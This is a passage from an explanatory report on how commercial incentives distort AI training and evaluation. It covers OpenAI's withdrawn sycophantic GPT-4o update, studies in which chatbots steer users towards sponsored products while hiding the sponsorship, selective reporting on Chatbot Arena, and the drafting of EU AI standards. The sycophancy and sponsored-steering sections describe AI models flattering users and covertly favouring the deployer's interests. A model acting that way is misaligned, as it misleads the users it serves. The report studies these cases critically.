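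When the facts eventually become known, a developer can check labellers' reports against them. Hao and Duan study drivers who report on traffic to a navigation service, which later checks their reports against road sensors and gives less weight to drivers who were wrong. They prove that this keeps drivers honest, and that the total shortfall compared with always trusting the most accurate driver grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If the service instead takes the median report, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the median ignores how accurate each driver has been. A developer may not have to check everything. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares spot checks alone with schemes that combine spot checks and peer prediction, and finds that spot checks alone need fewer checks to guarantee honest effort.

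Questions of taste have no correct answer to check labels against, so a developer can only look for suspicious patterns. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) tests this approach on simulated reviewers of scientific papers. The subtlest colluders alter scores only for papers close to the acceptance threshold, where a small change decides the outcome, and the detector looks for unusually strong disagreement with other reviewers on those papers. But an honest labeller with unusual views also disagrees with the others. A developer that removes labellers for disagreeing would lose some of the people whose preferences it knows least about. The test would also miss colluders who make up the majority.

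## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Training on human ratings can go wrong even when nobody misreports a preference. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are an interested party's account of its own failure, but OpenAI, unlike Microsoft after the Bing Chat episode, did explain how it had decided to launch.

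### How clicks became a reward

OpenAI first fine-tunes each update on examples of good answers, then trains it by reinforcement learning. The score used in reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier chats). It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

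OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows why they matter. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer leads by half a point on the primary signal, while the flattering answer leads by one point on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer's overall lead is

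$$0.5(1-w)-w=0.5-1.5w$$

The candid answer still scores 0.05 higher at a weight of 30%, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher at 40%. This modest change in weight reverses the direction of training on every prompt like this.

The users who clicked thumbs-up were presumably sincere. But someone who rates business advice right after reading it hasn't yet put her savings into the business, so her rating can't reflect how the advice turned out. In its first explanation, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A strategyproof training method, which gives users no reason to misreport their preferences, wouldn't have helped, because the model would still have learned from their sincere preference for flattery.

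### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI scores the model on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations), runs safety tests and has experienced staff chat with it. It also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. For the April update, the offline results generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

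Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The launch process did not test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-up clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on this test because of its flattery. Only the expert testers applied a different standard, and they had no figures to weigh against the other results. OpenAI launched the update, citing users' positive response, and later called this decision "the wrong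 call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

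Public ridicule did much to expose the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Other users who had just approved the model in a test probably missed the flattery because a single compliment can seem deserved. Flattery is easier to recognise once people compare notes and find that ChatGPT has called all of them geniuses.

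### A mistake or a stake?

OpenAI says it mistakenly trusted the numbers over its testers. Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, suggests a less innocent explanation. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version. The rate of return had by then become an important measure of success for the ChatGPT team. Three employees said that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged the problem, unless OpenAI was counting only formal test reports.

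On this second reading, nobody had to lie. Users and testers gave honest feedback, and the test results were accurate. But a company that gains from use and retention chose which signals to train the model on, which to evaluate it with, and how much weight to give objections that weren't backed by numbers. People who make such choices may sincerely believe that a popular model is a good one. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

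There is also evidence for OpenAI's version. The company withdrew the update within days and publicly accepted the blame, and the episode embarrassed it. Neither account suggests that anyone there wanted a flattering model. OpenAI also had aims besides retention. It went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have found too sycophantic, since he complained about the last couple of updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI stayed with that version to keep its gains in maths, science and coding.

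The April launch fits both readings, so it can't show which is right. A record of many launch decisions could, if it listed the testers' verdict, the usage figures and the decision for each candidate model. If OpenAI was making honest errors in weighing the evidence, it should also have sometimes rejected a popular model because it listened too much to its testers. If its stake in the outcome was responsible, nearly all the overruled objections would be to models that raised usage. The documents behind the April decision would also help, especially if they cited daily return as an argument for launching. In its explanations, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the A/B metrics but doesn't say how much they counted. Until such records are public, the fairest conclusion is that OpenAI made a real mistake in the direction its interests favoured, and that one case can't show whether this was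 a coincidence.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

A company's stake matters less if users can tell good advice from flattery, because the company would then have to give good advice to win their approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can tell the difference in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

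In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and its users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with those users. In the last experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm the participant about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove.

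Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the source for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, flattery made participants 62% and 43% surer that they were right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the real disputes, it made them 25% surer and 10% less willing. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

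Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Users who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion can't discount it when they rate responses, which helps explain why thumbs-up data can mislead a developer even when every rating is sincere.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so their experiments don't show how much people prefer flattery to a balanced answer that takes their side on some points, which is the choice a real developer would face. The claim that flattery served people worse also has stronger support in the imagined disputes, where a crowd had already judged the behaviour. In the live chats nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

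Return visits are also an ambiguous signal because the heaviest users may be doing badly. Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that treats frequent use as a sign of success would count these users among its most satisfied customers.

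### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to describe the known limitations of each update. Its most important commitment was to block launches over behaviour problems, including problems with personality, based on qualitative signals alone, even when A/B results look good. That rule could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI still judges its own testers' objections, and it didn't promise to disclose when it overrules them.

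OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback. This may not help if the company infers satisfaction from return visits, because the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery could score well on that measure too.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT researchers found it significantly improved in simulated mental health crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These outside tests are better evidence than OpenAI's own claims, but they cover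 mental health, and a model can handle a crisis well while still overpraising users' mediocre writing.

The launch of GPT-5 also bears on the dispute about motives, because OpenAI released a less flattering model and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but soon restored access for paying subscribers after a backlash, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

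Altman followed with a "code red" memo on 1 December, which Bloomberg described in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism took this as a plan to raise engagement even if that meant more sycophancy, but a developer could also make better use of user signals by discounting the ones that reward flattery. The memos show that the commercial pressure continued after the apology.

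OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, citing declining traffic. The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. In May 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model draw on more of a user's past chats and files, and on Gmail if connected, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). This change is a good reason to measure sycophancy again, because OpenAI had written in its 2025 explanation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

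### When a deployer's interest differs from the user's

OpenAI both trains ChatGPT and runs it. When another business deploys a model, it can promote its own interests through the system prompt, which the user usually doesn't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour those airlines but didn't require it. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between two flights, of which the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

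Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. They did so more often when the request hinted that the customer had a well-paid occupation (64% against 49%). In a separate experiment, the customer asked for a specific unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored flight |
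|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The models that recommended sponsored flights least often weren't the most open about sponsorship. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights in the second experiment, so fact-checking would not have caught the distortion, which came from what the answers included and left out.

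A shop assistant who steers customers to the brand that pays more does much the same, and a deployer may reasonably expect a model to follow its instructions. The models seemed to be following a request more than pursuing profit, since the commission rate had no consistent effect on their choices. But users commonly assume that a chatbot's answers are roughly objective. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the two models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

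*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether the steering works on people, which simulated customers can't show. In two experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% did. "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect, and most participants never noticed any steering.

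This also limits what a developer can learn from its deployers. A bookshop whose chatbot steered customers towards promoted books could truthfully report higher sales of those books and few complaints. If the developer used those figures to improve its model, it would be training the model to steer customers, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings trained GPT-4o to flatter users.

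Users can counter sponsored recommendations by changing their prompts. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the flight study on twelve models and found that they recommended the sponsored flight at a similar baseline rate (0.81, against 0.86 in the original). It also tested four prompts that customers could add themselves, and reports that a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models, presumably because a table puts the prices side by side. But customers have to think of asking for one, and most people in the e-book experiments had no idea that anyone was steering them.

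## Chatbot Arena and other benchmark scores that developers can influence

When OpenAI tested its April 2025 update on users, only OpenAI saw which version they preferred. Chatbot Arena collects public votes on which models people prefer, covering many developers, and publishes the results as a ranking. It began in 2023 as a university research project, later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena. A high rank is good advertising, so developers have a reason to influence the ranking, and they can do so even if every vote is honest.

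### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. She votes for the one she prefers, or for a tie, and then learns which models they were. Arena calls each comparison a battle. It fits scores to all the battles at once with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that reward models commonly use, stretched to a scale like that of chess ratings:

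$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of its battles, and one that leads by 20 should win 53%. Two models don't have to meet, because the formula can compare them through opponents they have both faced. Arena also calculates a margin of error for each score and takes it into account when it assigns ranks.

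This assumes the battles are a fair sample. If a developer could erase some of its model's losses, the formula would still produce a precise-looking score, but it would be too high. Erasing a model that did badly and keeping a near-identical one that did well has a similar effect.

### Meta's 27 private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) investigated private testing of unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. They had records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, but these couldn't show who was testing unreleased models. The site's operators remove private battles from the data they publish, even though LMArena promises in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". To find the private tests, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and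 asked the anonymous models who had made them. Asking this cancels the vote, so it didn't distort the ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see each variant's score privately, release the variant it liked best and never publish the other scores.

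The count is approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developer. Meta may also have looked unusual because the three-month period included the launch of Llama 4. Singh and colleagues did not see the private scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has several co-authors who worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and Cohere supplied some of the paper's data. Its criticism of the site therefore also comes from people with a stake. But most of its claims are factual, and the site's operators had fuller records to check them against and a strong reason to find mistakes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the paper's figures, but not the 27 private variants it reports Meta tested.

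Meta's entry on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' April 2025 statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

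### How much of the best score is luck

A Chatbot Arena score is partly luck because it depends on which users happened to vote on which prompts. A developer that tests many variants and keeps the best score will tend to keep a lucky one.

Suppose it tests $N$ equally good variants with a true score of $R$, and each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma$, which is the typical size of its random error. On average, the best measured score will be

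$$R+e_N\,\sigma$$

where $e_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will therefore look about 20 points better than it is.

A standard error of 10 points in a model's Chatbot Arena score is realistic. If the opponents are evenly matched and nobody votes for a tie, the standard error after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, so it takes about 1,200 votes to reduce it to 10.

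In practice, variants differ in quality, and picking a better one is a real gain. If their true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$, the best measured score lies $e_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above the variants' average. A share $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of that lead is real. The table shows the result for 27 variants and a standard error of 10.

| True spread of the variants ($\tau$) | Lead of the best measured score | Real part | Illusory part |
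|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

As the variants become more different, the developer gains more from testing them, but less of the gain is illusory.

Much of the dispute comes from mixing real differences between variants with luck. LMArena objected to a plot in the paper that appeared to show gains of 100 points or more. The plot drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that spread determined the size of the gain. The paper's text now describes simulated battles instead and puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, although its summary of findings still gives 100 points for ten variants. A 50-point gain implies that real differences and luck together produce a spread of about 27 points. If each variant had 1,000 votes, luck would account for only about a sixth of the gain, and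 the rest would be real.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the site's operators, draws the same distinction and argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. In a simulation based on real battles, the operators estimated that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so their estimate is plausible. But the site's rules let it list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, and the formula then gives 25 points for 50 variants and 22 points for 27 variants.

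The operators also argue that the bias soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and those votes played no part in choosing which variant to release. How soon depends on the number of votes. If a variant enters the ranking with 1,200 private votes and a bias of 20 points, 2,000 new votes reduce the bias to 7.5 points, and 10,800 reduce it to 2. Developers announce their scores at launch, when the bias is largest.

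Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, that gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it may well include a real difference.

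### What developers learn from the votes

Private tests also let developers see what the site's users ask. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or ask the site's operators for a 20% share. Running more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere ran three instead of one, the share it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

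The site also gave some developers' models many more battles than others'. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data the site has generated, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest developers often have several of them. It also says it reweights the battles to keep unequal sampling from biasing the scores. Even if this works, developers whose models are shown more often still get more user prompts.

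Old prompts are useful because users send some of them again. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, and 9% reappeared with at most small changes. To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the versions on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

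| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Against the same opponent, that rise would equal about 200 points on the site's scale, far more than chance could explain. But LMArena pointed out that nobody had shown a gain on the site itself, where people ask new questions and judge the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because models' results on it closely track their scores on the site (a correlation of 98.6%). That correlation describes models in general, though, and may not hold for models trained specifically on the site's data.

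Even a large real gain would not show what the model had become better at. The operators' first response, according to The Decoder, was that it is good if testing and data help developers meet millions of people's preferences. GPT-4o's sycophancy is a reason for caution about that argument. The site's users are also disproportionately software developers, and one published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. A company that wants a model to answer insurance claims may learn little from their votes.

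### Retired models

The operators had publicly listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that another 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. Counting both groups, 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones had been retired.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking because users' prompts change over time. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while Russian ones rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 keeps a score from a time when hardly anyone wrote in Russian. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When they retired one model halfway through, just as the second kind of task became more common, the final order of the four changed. If retirements leave two groups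 of models with no battles linking them, the formula can't compare the groups.

LMArena noted that the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything else. LMArena's own count, which included these models, was 40.9%.

### Whether everyone had the same chance

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few developers. LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, more than for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their own study, and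 said that Cohere had never submitted any before.

Both sides have a point. The operators had disclosed that they tested unreleased models. But in the same reply they promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version didn't. Even if every developer is allowed to do this, it favours those who know they can, and especially those who can afford to build 27 variants.

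### What Arena changed

LMArena promised to publish clearer information about model retirements and the rule on multiple variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

LMArena carried out most of this within five months. In its policy of 8 September, LMArena (2025) stated that all developers may test multiple variants and that a public list records every retired model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label for unsettled scores appeared on 18 September. The label applies to any model first tested anonymously, however many variants its developer tried, which is stricter than what LMArena had promised. But it stays only until there are "enough" fresh votes, and the policy no longer specifies how many.

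A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), deals with the Llama 4 problem. Developers that want a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model from the ranking until it can test the public version. The policy also answers part of the complaint about unequal data by making the chance of appearing in a battle "typically uniform" for public models. Under the 2025 version, models with higher scores were more likely to appear.

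Arena has not adopted the recommendation that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, to stop developers from choosing which scores to publish. The newest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model during testing and receive its results privately. The policy states no limit on the number of variants a developer can test, and Arena doesn't publish how many were tested. Only public models are protected from this selection, because Arena won't stop testing them once it has begun.

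Arena could easily remove the remaining bias from luck by discarding the private votes and calculating each public score from new votes alone. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July, though it gave no reason for doing so.

### Arena's own stake

During this period, Chatbot Arena, which ranks the models, became a company. In May 2025, three weeks after the paper appeared, it raised $100 million from a group led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the University of California's investment office. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reports a valuation of $600 million at the time, citing a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources.

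In September LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. When it announced a further $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with and put its annualized sales in December at more than $30 million. By June 2026 annualized sales had reached $100 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's October funding round. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round.

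Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks, so it has a reason to keep large developers happy, for example by letting them test in private and leave poor scores unpublished. It also has a reason to be strict, since its customers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusts. *Investing in LMArena*, published by its investor a16z, lists "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's challenges.

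None of these sources offers evidence that a payment has changed a score. If Arena altered scores to favour a company, it would risk being caught, because outsiders can rerun the published calculation on the data it releases. That gives them less protection against choices about what to measure that favour some companies. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. UA.News reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking. That may simply be because they behaved best, but the ranking also depends on decisions about what counts as an unauthorised action and how heavily to weigh it, and the companies most affected by those decisions include Arena's customers.

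### Funding, software and criticism at other benchmarks

Arena sells its services to developers, and one developer, OpenAI, funded the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute, presented this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 without disclosing the funding. It disclosed the funding that December, when OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check OpenAI's results. Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

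Readers who saw the record score needed to know that OpenAI had seen much of the test. Some of the mathematicians might also have declined to take part, or asked for stronger safeguards, if they had known who was paying. Still, funding a difficult test doesn't make its questions easier, and the arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

ARC-AGI-3 raises a different problem, because honestly reported scores for the same model can differ widely. The benchmark consists of small interactive environments whose rules players must work out. To play them, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it each observation, manages its memory and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness,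 which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

The higher score measures what the model can do with its maker's own tools, which is a reasonable thing to test. The lower score is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark depends on the higher score. Readers could see this because ARC Prize ran both tests and published both results on the same day. If OpenAI had run the tests itself and published only the 99.9%, readers would not have known how much the harness contributed.

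Developers can also influence a benchmark's reputation by criticising it. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether models can solve problems in real software projects. OpenAI sells coding models, so it may gain if people stop trusting a test on which a rival does well. It is also well placed to find a test's faults, since it has the models, the computing power and a commercial reason to study failures.

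Outsiders can check the audit's claims. If OpenAI says that a task rejects correct solutions, another programmer can write a correct solution and see whether it passes. The choice of tasks also needs checking, because a selective audit can raise a model's score even if every criticism is accurate. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and its maker examines only the 40 it failed and shows that 20 of those are faulty. Removing the 20 raises the score to 75%, but some of the 60 tasks it passed may also be faulty, for instance because their tests accept wrong solutions. A fair audit would examine a random sample of all the tasks, or at least the failures of several competing models.

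### Which remedies would work

Publishing a list of every submission would let readers correct for selection. Milgrom's buyer could discount a salesman's three best results because she knew there were thirty. Similarly, a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can subtract up to 20 points. The list could appear after launch and leave out the variants' names, so it wouldn't have to reveal a company's plans. Medical researchers already do something similar by registering clinical trials before they begin. But Arena can list only the tests it runs, and a developer can compare variants on its own users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

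A stricter rule, which Singh and colleagues recommend along with a limit on the number of variants per developer, would forbid developers to withdraw scores. This would expose weak variants as well as lucky ones. It might also discourage developers from bringing early models to the site, which would deprive them of useful feedback and users of the chance to try the models. Scoring each model only on votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant would remove the part of the gain that comes from luck and leave the real part. It wouldn't reduce the advantage of having more data or stop developers from training models to please voters.

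Held-out questions, which the developer never sees, make it harder to train on the answers. They also help detect such training, because a model that has learned the shared questions should do noticeably worse on the hidden ones. Small sets can detect only large differences. With 50 hidden problems and a true score of 25%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the model's score on the hidden problems would have to differ by roughly 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Hidden questions also become less reliable if a developer can submit many variants, because the developer learns a little from each score about which changes help, and picking the highest score again favors lucky results.

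The most direct way to check a published score is for outsiders to rerun the test. A new run on new questions or new votes still has random error, but nobody has selected it for being favourable. Outsiders can also use the same test harness for every model. They need lasting access to do this, so Arena's rule that developers must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days is useful, though a month is short for a careful study. Outsiders can't learn from a rerun how many variants a developer discarded. But they would have caught Meta's use of a customised Llama 4, because they would have been testing the version that people could download.

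## Company experts on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards

The committee that drafts Europe's technical standards for AI does not publish the minutes of its meetings or a list of its members' employers, whereas Arena publishes enough of its voting data for outsiders to recalculate its ranking. The committee's decisions may matter more to a company than any ranking, because a company that follows the finished standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

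The law in question is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of it deals with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. The Act describes in general terms what these systems must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. (Developers of general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice.)

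### From a request to a legal presumption

In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more standards organisations to write the standards. It sent its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was law, to two private bodies called CEN and CENELEC. It amended the request in 2025.
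2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC had already set up a Joint Technical Committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work by consensus. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They can explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote.
3. **Public enquiry and vote.** Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. The members of CEN and CENELEC, which are those national bodies, then hold a formal vote.
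4. **Review.** The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
5. **Publication.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. National governments and the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

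Publication creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that anyone who follows the standard is legally assumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In a draft of its amended request, the European Commission states that the presumption doesn't extend to requirements the standard leaves out.

Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard to show that they comply. But European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the September 2025 letter that opened her inquiry, that following one can in practice be the only way. She also cited a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them.

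### What the experts get to decide

Suppose a standard has to limit the gap in a recruitment system's accuracy between women and men. A company whose system has a gap of four percentage points would prefer a limit of five points to a limit of two. Its expert can argue for five without saying anything false. If a system is 90% accurate for both women and men, a test on 1,000 of each will still show a gap of two points or more about 14% of the time by chance. A two-point limit would therefore fail some good systems.

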